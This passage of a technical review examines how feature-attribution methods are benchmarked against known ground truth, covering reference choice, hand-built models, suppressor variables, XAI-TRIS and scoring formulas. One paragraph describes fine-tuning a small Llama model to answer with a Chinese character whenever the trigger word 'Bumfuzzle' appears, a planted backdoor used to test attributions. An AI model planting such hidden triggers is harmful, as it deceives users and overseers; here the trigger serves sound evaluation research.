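Integrated Gradients gives two different results because its formula multiplies each pixel's average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, the distance from the reference. If the reference is the true background, this distance is zero for background pixels, so they get no attribution. If the reference is black, the distance is 20, and the network reacts erratically to black and the shades in between. The attributions then cover the change in output from an all-black image to the actual one, and the background pixels do contribute to that change. They are correct for a different comparison from the one in the answer key, much as the bank's two reference applicants gave two correct attributions. A suitable reference is hard to choose for real photographs because nobody knows which colour a network treats as empty.

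LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so its score depends on how well the superpixels fit the patches. The superpixels from Segment Anything, a large pretrained segmentation model, fitted best. Even a perfect outline of each patch would reach an F1 of at most about 0.67, because only about half of a patch's pixels have its colour, so precision can't be much above 0.5.

DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can locate relevant features but can't reliably determine whether they raise or lower the model's output. However, they ran it with the same black reference that made Integrated Gradients assign random signs to the background, so some of DeepSHAP's errors may come from the reference.

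### Removal-based scores against a known ranking

Since the ground truth gives a ranking of the methods, the researchers could check whether removal-based scores agree with it. They tested insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which removes $N$ random pixels many times and correlates the change in output with the pixels' total attribution. All three scores replaced removed pixels with black. The table shows the reported Spearman rank correlations with the F1 ranking, where 1 is full agreement.

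| Score | With odd behaviour on unseen colours | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The numbers are weak evidence that unfamiliar colours mislead these scores, though the idea is plausible. The two columns use different answer keys, with only the positive pixels in the first and all relevant pixels in the second. For deletion, the ranks that Zhang and colleagues print for eight methods are identical in both conditions, so only the change of key can explain a difference between the columns. For insertion, the printed ranks give correlations of −0.36 and 0.76 instead of the reported 0.02 and 0.42, and the main change in rank is DeepSHAP's move from last to first. The appendix is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed the odd behaviour in the second condition.

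They also built a network that counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Black really is the empty colour in this task, and the correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00. But they had adapted the scores to the task so that the scores effectively counted the relevant pixels removed, which almost guaranteed close agreement.

### One behaviour per model

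In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of a program on its own. They pair each hand-built model with a single behaviour, such as a feature that cancels another.

Lee and colleagues' image experiments used ordinary trained networks, and the results show why they wanted hand-built ones. They placed shapes on textured backgrounds that carried no information about the label. About 95% of the attribution fell inside the shape in convolutional networks, compared with about 70% in vision transformers. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and can combine information from any of them. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformers attend more to the background, but the attribution methods could also work less well on transformers. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations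 and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes this kind of uncertainty about whether a bad score is the fault of the method or the model.

For tabular data, the researchers built eight kinds of model by hand and trained an ordinary network on the same data for comparison. In the conflict test, one feature cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the interaction test, one feature sets the weight of another, such as when salary counts for more in an older applicant's credit score. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, so lower is better.

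| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

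A designer who knows a model's weights must still choose how to divide the credit among features. Suppose salary has a weight of 1 for young applicants and 3 for old ones, and an old applicant has a salary of 1. Lee and colleagues set salary to zero first and age second, which gives salary a credit of 3 and age 0. The Shapley values are 2 for salary and 1 for age, so even a method that calculates them exactly counts as wrong. The reverse order would give salary 1 and age 2, and the researchers use that order in the conflict test, where they remove the cancelling feature first. Part of the error for Shapley sampling in both tests therefore comes from how they define the correct answer.

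One of the tests exposed a fault in how Captum, a widely used software library, implemented DeepLIFT. Some features in this model add the same amount to every class score, so they have no effect on the probabilities and should get no attribution. Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step, which Captum applied to the probabilities although DeepLIFT's designers had recommended it for the class scores. When they applied the step to the class scores instead, the error fell to zero. On the trained network, the uncorrected version had an error of only 0.002, so a developer who tested only trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

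### Features that matter by being absent

Hand-built benchmarks can also give conflicting answers for the same behaviour. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built an image network out of logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$ computes "A and B", $A + B$ capped at 1 computes "A or B", and $1 - A$ computes "not A". Four convolutional layers recognise small patterns, and three more layers check which patterns are present or absent at certain positions.

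Some classes require that a pattern be absent, and Brandt and colleagues expect an attribution to show this. None of the 14 methods they tested fully did. The formula for Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives an absent pattern zero attribution, because the pattern has the same value as the reference. The method still had the best overall score, 0.94 out of 1.

XAI-Units tests the same behaviour. Its motivating example is a heart rate of zero, which matters a great deal to a diagnosis. But its ground truth is the change in output when a feature is set to zero, so the correct attribution for a feature that is already zero is zero. Integrated Gradients gives that attribution and had an error of 0.000 on this test, although Brandt and colleagues count the same attribution as a mistake.

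Brandt and colleagues' network also needs a convention for "or" gates when both inputs are 1. The ground truth gives each input half the credit, whereas occlusion credits neither. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) extended the approach to hand-built vision transformers and again found that methods failed to explain a class by the absence of a feature.

### Classifiers made of rules

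A hand-built model doesn't have to be a neural network. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) generated transparent classifiers, so the reason for each decision is known by design. For example, the bank's model could reject anyone with income below 2 and savings below 1, a rule that doesn't use the phone digit.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that rule-based classifiers only suit attribution methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Such a classifier can test LIME or KernelSHAP, but not most methods designed for neural networks. Its output is constant except for sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and it has no layers for Grad-CAM to use.

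The designer can easily make the rules longer. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) used 1,000 classifiers with 2, 4, 6 or 8 conditions to test methods that give explanations as rules. One method, GeneticRule, always recovered the exact rule when the rule was short, but with eight conditions, 11% of its answers were inconsistent with the classifier.

*Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, a guide to the teex software library, uses Guidotti's generator to produce datasets with importance scores. It notes that Guidotti designed the generator to make classifiers, not data. When a new network is trained on such a dataset, the scores are ground truth only for the data.

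### Does a failure count if the network is unrealistic?

The main objection to all these models is that nobody uses networks like them. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism to get a ground truth, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. For example, its colour detectors respond to one exact shade but not to neighbouring shades, and there is no reason to expect this of a trained network. If the background's red value is 20 and the target's is 255, the red detector responds only in the last 0.4% of the path that Integrated Gradients follows. A program that samples the slope at 50 evenly spaced points can miss this stretch.

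Zhang and colleagues respond by treating passing and failing differently. Suppose someone claims that a method scores at least $\gamma$ on every model in some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all convolutional networks. A single model in $\mathcal{F}$ with a lower score disproves the claim, but a good score on one model is only weak evidence about the others.

It is easy to find passing scores that are very weak evidence for a method. In *OpenXAI* (2022), plain gradients and Integrated Gradients both scored a perfect 1.000 on a logistic regression model. The gradient of such a model is always a positive multiple of its coefficients, so plain gradients always recover the coefficients' order.

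The argument about failures is logically sound, but it depends on what $\mathcal{F}$ contains. A failure on a hand-built convolutional network refutes a claim about all convolutional networks. But most users only need a method to work on trained networks, and they may not learn much about those from a hand-built one. In the conflict test, for example, the error of Integrated Gradients was almost three times as large on the hand-built model as on the trained one.

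Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread the conflict over many neurons, so that fewer slopes drop to zero. This can't be the whole explanation for Integrated Gradients, which gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, however they arrange their neurons. The functions themselves must differ somewhere along the path. Take a feature $x$ between 0 and 1 and a cancelling feature $c$ that is always 0 or 1. Two functions that agree on all such data are

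$$f(x,c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c) \quad \text{and} \quad g(x,c) = x(1 - c).$$

At $(1, 1)$, with a reference of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(0, 0)$ for $f$ and $(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ for $g$. The ground truth in XAI-Units would be $(1, -1)$ for both. The hand-built model behaves like $f$, while a trained network may have learned a function closer to $g$.

How a hand-built network should resemble a trained one depends on the attribution method. For Integrated Gradients, it should behave like a trained network between the data points as well as on them. For Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which use the inner layers, the arrangement of neurons matters too. Results can differ even between kinds of trained network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight image architectures and found that rankings from convolutional networks didn't reliably carry over to transformers.

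A failure on a hand-built network therefore matters most when the developer can find its cause and show that trained networks share it. The black reference failure meets this condition, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$ whatever the network's weights are. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the reference made Integrated Gradients highlight different objects in photographs classified by VGG16, a standard trained network. The Captum fault was in the code, so it needed fixing even though it did little harm on the trained network. The conflict failure is a less clear case, since its size depends on the network's behavior at values of $c$ that never occur in the data.

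As a compromise, Lee and colleagues also trained one known behaviour into a real language model. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". An aggressively trained version gave a clear result, with removing one word at a time scoring 1.00 and Integrated Gradients 0.04 on a score that rises with the trigger word's share of the attribution. But this version solved only 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50% for the original model. A more gently trained version kept its maths ability, but no method scored above 0.08 on it, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the methods had failed or the model was also using other words.

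## What is the correct attribution when features are correlated?

A benchmark designer who knows the data and the model exactly must still decide what counts as important. When features are correlated, a model may use one of them only to remove noise from another, and researchers disagree about whether such a feature should receive any attribution.

### Four methods, three answers

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recording. One channel picks up the signal of interest, $s$, mixed with a disturbance, $d$, such as the heartbeat. A second channel picks up only the disturbance:

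$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Suppose $s$ is also the label, and $s$ and $d$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ then recovers $s$ exactly. The second channel is a suppressor variable. It is independent of the label, but the model needs it to cancel the noise in the first channel.

When $s = 2$ and $d = 1$, the input is $(3, 1)$ and the output is 2. How much of that output should an attribution method assign to $x_2$?

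Gradient times input multiplies the slope, −1, by the value, 1, and gives −1.

Interventional Shapley values fill in missing features from their marginal distribution, regardless of the known features' values. Both features average zero, so the expected output is 0 with neither feature known, 3 with only $x_1$, −1 with only $x_2$, and 2 with both. Adding $x_2$ changes the expected output by −1 whether or not $x_1$ is known, so its value is −1. This is again the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which holds for interventional values in any linear model, even if the features are correlated.

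Conditional Shapley values, which XAI-Bench uses as its ground truth, also take into account what the known features reveal about the missing ones. If the model knows only that $x_1 = 3$, its best guess is that half of this is disturbance, because $s$ and $d$ vary equally. The expected output is then $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$. If it knows only $x_2$, it has learned nothing about $s$, and the expected output stays at 0. So

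$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0 - 0) + (2 - 1.5)\big] = 0.25.$$

The sign is now positive, because the disturbance turned out to be smaller than $x_1$ alone had suggested.

Haufe's pattern reverses the question. A weight describes how the model turns a channel into an output, while the pattern describes how strongly the output shows up in each channel:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

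Here the output is $s$, with variance 1. $s + d$ has covariance 1 with $s$, and $d$ has covariance 0 with $s$, so $x_2$ gets 0. The pattern describes the whole dataset rather than a single input, and its entries don't add up to the output.

The methods differ just as much on a second model, $g(x) = x_1$, which ignores the second channel. The conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ is 0.5, because knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 1 if $x_2$ is added first and changes nothing if it is added second. Its pattern value is also 0.5, which is the covariance of $d$ with $s + d$, 1, divided by the output's variance, 2.

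| Attribution to $x_2$ at (3, 1) | $f = x_1 - x_2$ | $g = x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −1 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley value | −1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Haufe's pattern | 0 | 0.5 |

The pattern gives the second channel no credit when the model uses it, and some credit when the model doesn't.

### The case for giving a suppressor no credit

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, which requires any feature that a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the label. By this standard, the attributions −1 and 0.25 are both false positives.

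The requirement suits people who want to learn about the world from a model. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. An accurate model will correct for age, and an attribution method will then highlight age. A doctor could wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor for the disease, or that the model is wrong because it relies on age.

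A suppressor can get the largest weight. In another of the 2013 examples, the two classes have the same average in the second channel, and that channel's correlation with the label is only 0.04, but the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. For this reason, neuroscientists still convert weights into patterns, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

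The best argument for this position is that it is unclear what "using" a feature means. If the heart beats harder and $d$ rises from 1 to 2, the input changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(4, 2)$, but the output stays at 2. The model needs the second channel to keep the heartbeat from affecting its output. Similarly, a large attribution to a protected attribute, such as sex in a hiring model, may mean that the model discriminates or that it is removing the attribute's influence from another feature.

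*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how common methods behave on a similar two-class problem. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both kinds of Shapley value all gave the suppressor some credit whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. The suppressor got no credit from the pattern or from a version of Shapley values that, for a linear model, multiplies each feature's weight by that feature's correlation with the label.

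Removal-based scores can't establish which attribution is correct, because a method can score better by giving credit to suppressors. In the heartbeat example, setting $x_2$ to zero raises the model's average squared error from 0 to 1, and setting $x_1$ to zero raises it to 2. The suppressor is therefore half as important by this measure as the channel with the signal.

### The case for reporting what the model uses

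The opposing view is that an attribution should describe the model, regardless of how the features are related in the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the real features of an object from the numbers fed into the model. In the world, a stronger heartbeat changes both channels, but an engineer can overwrite the second input with 2 and leave the first at 3, which lowers the output from 2 to 1. In this technical sense the inputs cause the output, and −1 correctly describes the effect of the change.

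An engineer needs this information because the output rises from 2 to 3 if the second electrode comes loose and reads 0. Someone who saw an attribution of 0 for that channel might disconnect it to save money.

Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused features has to know every feature the model uses, and that different users can require different notions of a correct explanation. But they argue that knowing which features the model uses isn't enough for most of the purposes people have in mind. A user can't tell from the value −1 whether the second channel contains the signal or only helps to clean it up, and so has to know about the data as well as the model.

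Janzing and colleagues also object to conditional Shapley values. If two binary features are always equal and each is 1 half the time, a model that returns the first has an output 0.5 above average at $(1, 1)$. Conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.25, even though the model never uses the second. Interventional Shapley values give the first feature 0.5 and the second 0.

The usual objection to interventional values, as to removal-based scores, is that computing them means running the model on unfamiliar inputs. If a table contains a person's height in both centimetres and inches, changing only one of them describes a person who can't exist. The heartbeat example avoids this problem because any combination of the two channels can occur.

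### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither kind of Shapley value is right in general. They recommend interventional values for a bank explaining its own loan model. They trained a logistic regression on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

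This experiment favours interventional values almost by construction, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in the score from setting that feature to its average. The experiment also measures only the bank's prediction. An applicant who changes a suppressor may get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes a related criticism of the "true to the model" approach, that it separates the model from the setting in which people use it.

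In their second experiment, on discovery, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to select one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. Conditional values spread credit over correlated genes, and a biologist choosing genes for further tests would rather do that than miss the gene that matters. But the researchers could also spread credit by training an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, and keeping the interventional values.

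Conditional values are "true to the data" only in this loose sense, and they don't satisfy Haufe and Wilming's requirement, as the 0.25 shows.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer a more precise vocabulary. They define several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant, and five of them split evenly enough on the heartbeat example to explain the dispute:

| Kind of relevance | Question | Is $x_2$ relevant? |
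|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Is $x_2$ associated with the label? | No |
| Conditional | Does $x_2$ add information once $x_1$ is known? | Yes |
| Risk-based | Does the lowest possible error rise without $x_2$? | Yes, from 0 to 0.5 |
| Functional | Does $f$ change when $x_2$ alone changes? | Yes |
| Causal | Does changing $x_2$ in the world change the label? | No |

The 0.5 is the average squared error of $x_1/2$, the best prediction from the first channel alone. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods together only if the methods target the same kind of relevance. Many published rankings break this rule by comparing methods that target different kinds.

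### XAI-TRIS

XAI-TRIS is the main image benchmark built on the no-credit view. Its forerunner, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), used only linear problems and found that many popular methods performed poorly on them. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) added three non-linear tasks.

Each image has 64 × 64 grey pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. In three of the tasks, the program adds the shapes to a noisy background:

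$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{background},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the signal. The ground truth is the set of pixels covered by the shapes. In the two tasks with a single shape in a fixed place, it includes both possible places, as with Zhou and colleagues' watermarks.

The three backgrounds are white noise, correlated noise, and photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. White noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Correlated noise is white noise that has been heavily blurred, so a pixel outside the shape resembles the noise under the shape and can act as a suppressor.

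Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They trained a linear model on the linear task, and both a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all four tasks. They chose $\alpha$ so that average test accuracy was at least 80%. The table shows the settings for the two noise backgrounds.

| Task | Difference between the classes | $\alpha$, white / correlated | Convolutional network's accuracy, white / correlated |
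|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | T at top left, or L at bottom right | 0.03 / 0.02 | 90.1% / 99.9% |
| MULT | Same shapes, multiplied into the background | 0.64 / 0.04 | 100.0% / 98.5% |
| RIGID | T or L, moved and rotated at random | 0.575 / 0.375 | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| XOR | T and L with the same sign, or opposite signs | 0.1 / 0.1 | 100.0% / 100.0% |

They tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and several versions of SHAP, mostly with default settings. They also included four deliberately uninformative controls that a real method should beat: two edge filters, random values and the image itself.

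Most methods did worse on correlated noise than on white noise. The drop was clearest in the RIGID task, when measured by the share of attribution that fell on the shape. No method was best in every case, and an edge filter beat nearly all of them on RIGID and XOR images with correlated noise. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Haufe's idea to neural networks, did well on the linear task but poorly when the shapes moved around. Two networks that classified equally well could also get very different attribution scores.

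Clark and colleagues attribute the drop on correlated noise to suppressors. The linear model's accuracy on the linear task supports part of this explanation. It rose from 89.7% with white noise to 100.0% with correlated noise, even though the signal was weaker. The model probably learned to subtract the smooth background around a shape, which is what a suppressor allows.

But the signal strength, $\alpha$, usually changed along with the background, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation. In MULT, $\alpha$ was 16 times as large for white noise as for correlated noise. XOR is the fairest comparison, since $\alpha$ was 0.1 for both.

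If the networks subtract nearby background, the extra attribution is not false, because a method that highlights that background is describing the networks correctly. XAI-TRIS still gives such a method the same kind of penalty as one that scatters attribution over pixels the network ignores. A developer who sees a low score therefore has to check the network with paired inputs before deciding that the method is broken.

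### When no feature is informative alone

The statistical association property is problematic when features interact. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be $x_1 x_2$ (the XOR problem). Each feature alone is independent of the label, but together they determine it.

The expected output of a model that computes $x_1 x_2$ is 0 unless both features are known. At $(1, 1)$, the output is 1, and both kinds of Shapley value give each feature ½. Haufe's pattern gives both features 0 because neither covaries with the output. Under the association property, neither feature could receive credit, although the output depends on nothing else. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that non-linear problems need further work.

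The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same structure. A pixel inside the T is bright in half the images of each class and dark in the other half, so by itself it is independent of the label. Clark and colleagues say their ground truth for this task matches the association-based definition, but it doesn't for single pixels. Their ground truth relies on a broader rule in the same paper, which also includes features the designer connected to the label by construction.

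One fix is to credit any feature that adds information once the others are known. Both XOR features then receive credit, but so does the suppressor $x_2$, because it adds a great deal of information once $x_1$ is known.

A suppressor can be impossible to tell apart from a feature that is part of the signal, as in the XOR problem. Suppose that the signal $s$ and the disturbance $d$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first channel records the signal multiplied by the disturbance, $x_1 = s d$, and the second records the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The label is $s$, which equals $x_1 x_2$. Every combination of features and label occurs as often as in the XOR problem, so the best model is the same. Yet a designer who built the data this way would call $x_2$ a suppressor, while the designer of the XOR problem would call it half of the signal. No method that uses only the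 data and the model can satisfy both. The two problems differ only in how the data arose, which a user with real data often doesn't know.

### What this means for a developer

Which behaviour counts as a fault depends on the benchmark. In the heartbeat example, a method that gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1 passes a test based on interventions, such as the one in FunnyBirds, but fails one based on association with the label. If the developer tries to fix this by switching to the pattern, the new method passes the association test but fails the intervention test. It will also give $x_2$ a nonzero attribution in the model $g$, which doesn't use $x_2$, and this is wrong by both standards.

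Developers should write down the question they want attributions to answer before choosing a benchmark. For debugging a program or predicting what happens when a sensor fails, the correct attribution should be determined by intervening on the model's inputs. For finding genes or brain regions related to an outcome, it should be determined by how the data were generated.

If the correct attribution depends only on the data, a scorer can get it right without looking at the model. Correlating each feature with the label gives $x_2$ zero for both $f$ and $g$, and for any other model trained on those channels. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) avoided this shortcut in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, which introduces PatternLocal, a version of the pattern for non-linear models. They related the features to a local approximation of the model's output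 instead of the label, because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

Testing a method on both $f$ and $g$ is an easy way to find out whether it measures what the model uses or what is associated with the label. If it measures what the model uses, $x_2$ should get −1 for $f$ and 0 for $g$. If it measures association with the label, $x_2$ should get 0 for both, which none of the four methods in the first table achieves. The product of weight and correlation does, but it doesn't show that $f$ depends on the second channel. For a linear model, the developer can report the weight and the correlation separately. Both are needed to identify the channel as a suppressor, which has a weight of −1 and a correlation of 0 here.

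These differences are harder to see on benchmarks with independent features. In an accurate linear model with independent features, every feature with a nonzero weight is also associated with the label, so both standards pick out the same features. A developer who tests only on such data may not discover which standard the method follows until someone applies it to correlated data.

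## How is an attribution scored against the answer, and what can the score hide?

After a designer decides which features count as important, a program scores each attribution by comparing it with that answer. The choice of scoring formula matters because two standard scores can rank the same pair of attributions in opposite orders.

### Six scores and two maps

Suppose an input has ten features in a row, and the designer planted the first three. Map A puts all its attribution on the second feature. Map B puts 0.2 on each planted feature and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the remaining seven, about 0.057 each. In the formulas below, $G$ is the set of planted features, $k$ is its size, and $a_i \geq 0$ is the attribution of feature $i$.

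The mass share is the part of the total attribution that falls on planted features:

$$\text{mass share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Map A gets 1.0 and map B gets 0.6. Arras and colleagues call this score relevance mass accuracy, Clark and colleagues call it importance mass accuracy, and Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, call it attribution focus level. Precision in AttributionLab has the same formula when the ground truth is binary.

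The top-$k$ share looks only at $T_k$, the $k$ features with the highest attributions:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ share} = \frac{|T_k \cap G|}{k}.$$

Map B scores 1.0. Map A has nine features tied at zero, so if the program breaks those ties in favor of unplanted features, Map A's top three include only one planted feature and it scores 1/3.

Intersection over union (IoU) requires a yes-or-no decision about each feature. If $M$ is the set of features the program keeps, then

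$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}.$$

When $M$ is the top $k$, this equals $s/(2-s)$, where $s$ is the top-$k$ share, so it adds nothing new about a single input.

The area under the precision-recall curve takes the whole ranking into account. If $r_i$ is the rank of planted feature $i$ and $P(r)$ is the share of the top $r$ features that are planted, then

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in G} P(r_i).$$

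In map A, the planted features rank 1st, 9th and 10th, so the score is $(1 + 2/9 + 3/10)/3 = 0.51$. This is a poor result, because random orderings of these ten features average 0.45. Baer's software can correct the score for how common planted features are.

The area under the precision-recall curve is a stricter score than the AUC that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, 100 of them planted, and a map ranks 100 wrong pixels first and the planted ones next. The AUC is 0.99, because a planted pixel still outranks a random other pixel 99% of the time, but the area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.31.

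The earth mover's distance treats both the attribution and the answer as piles of earth with a total of 1. It is the cheapest way of turning one into the other, where $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from $i$ to $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance. Clark and colleagues turn it into a score by dividing by the largest possible distance:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\min_f \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}}{d_{\max}}.$$

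For map A, a third of the mass moves one step left and another third moves one step right, so the earth mover's distance is 2/3 and the score is 0.93.

Finally, if the designer knows an exact value $g_i$ for each feature, such as a Shapley value or the measured effect of an intervention, the program can compute the correlation between the two lists:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}.$$

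| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Mass share | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Top-3 share | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| IoU, top three features | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| IoU, all features above 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Earth mover's score | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Correlation, exact values ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, exact values 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The last two rows show that either map could be the better one. Map A misses two of the three planted features if the network relies equally on all of them, but it is nearly perfect if the network relies almost entirely on the second. The other scores can't distinguish these cases because they use only the list of planted features.

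Correlation can also hide errors, because adding the same amount to every feature's attribution doesn't change it. It therefore doesn't penalize map B for the attribution spread over the seven wrong features. A map with 0.101 on each planted feature and just under 0.1 on each of the others would also get 1.00.

The earth mover's score depends on where the planted features are. If they were the first, fifth and tenth features, and map A put all its attribution on the fifth, map A would score 0.67 and map B would score 0.93. The score therefore makes little sense for tables, because their columns have no natural distance between them.

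### What happens to a map before scoring

Most of these scores require one non-negative number per feature, but many attribution methods produce signed numbers, with three per pixel for colour images. How these numbers are converted can change the result as much as the choice of score.

When the bank compares an applicant with the average one, its attributions for income, savings and phone digit are (3, −4, 0). Savings are the most important feature if the program takes absolute values, but keeping only positive values gives them 0. Combining colour channels raises a similar problem. If red gets 5 and green gets −5, adding them gives the pixel 0, while adding their absolute values gives it 10.

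Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the channels, so they tried ten ways and reported the best one for each method and score. For the mass share, the best way usually involved squaring the values. Squaring gives high values more weight, so it would raise map B's mass share from 0.60 to 0.84 without changing the order of its features. A developer who compares a new method with published scores therefore needs to combine the channels in the same way.

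Absolute values also give full credit to a method that finds the right feature but gets its sign wrong, as DeepSHAP often did in AttributionLab. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) defends using absolute values only for tests of location. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, propose a score that rewards positive attribution inside the object and negative attribution outside it. This makes sense if the object can only raise the class score. But if a designer plants a feature that lowers the class score, a correct negative attribution inside the planted region would lose points. The designer of a synthetic benchmark usually knows the right sign and can check the attribution against it directly.

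Normalisation puts maps on a common scale. *Does Explainability Transfer?* used min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value and then divides by the new maximum. This would make map B perfect, because the seven wrong features share the lowest value and drop to zero. The evaluation in *Playing the network backward* (2026) divides by the largest absolute value instead, which would leave map B's mass share at 0.60.

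Programs also differ in how they treat an all-zero map, whose mass share is 0/0. Arras and colleagues discarded such maps when they tested Grad-CAM. *Attribution Through the Decoder* adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so an all-zero map scores zero. Discarding these maps can make a method look better than it is, so developers who do this should report how many they discarded.

Blurring helps methods that produce speckled maps, but its effect depends on the size and spacing of the planted features. Averaging each value with its two neighbours gives map A a value of ⅓ on each planted feature, and therefore a perfect result on every score that uses only the list of planted features. If the planted features were far apart, the same blur would cut map A's mass share from 1 to ⅓.

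Thresholding discards everything below a cutoff, including large errors. Kim and colleagues give an example with two objects, of which only the first is relevant. A map gives each pixel of the first object 1, each pixel of the second 0.8, and the background almost nothing. The mass shares of the two objects are 0.75 and 0.24. But when the program keeps only as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the first object has, the IoU is 1 for the first object and 0 for the second. In their experiments, as they added irrelevant objects to the images, the mass share on the relevant ones fell, while the IoU barely changed.

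Pixel accuracy, which also uses a threshold, is the share of pixels that a map correctly classifies as inside or outside the object. If the object covers 5% of the image, an empty map is 95% accurate. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly found that pixel accuracy separated methods less clearly than IoU did.

### Should a miss cost as much as a false positive?

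A false positive is attribution on a feature that wasn't planted, and a miss is a planted feature that gets no attribution. Clark and colleagues chose scores that penalise false positives more than misses, because a network may use only some of a shape's pixels.

Among several hypothetical maps compared using the earth mover's score, one that covered part of the shape scored better than one that traced its outline, which scored worst. Scoring outlines poorly is useful because an edge filter also produces them, without using the network.

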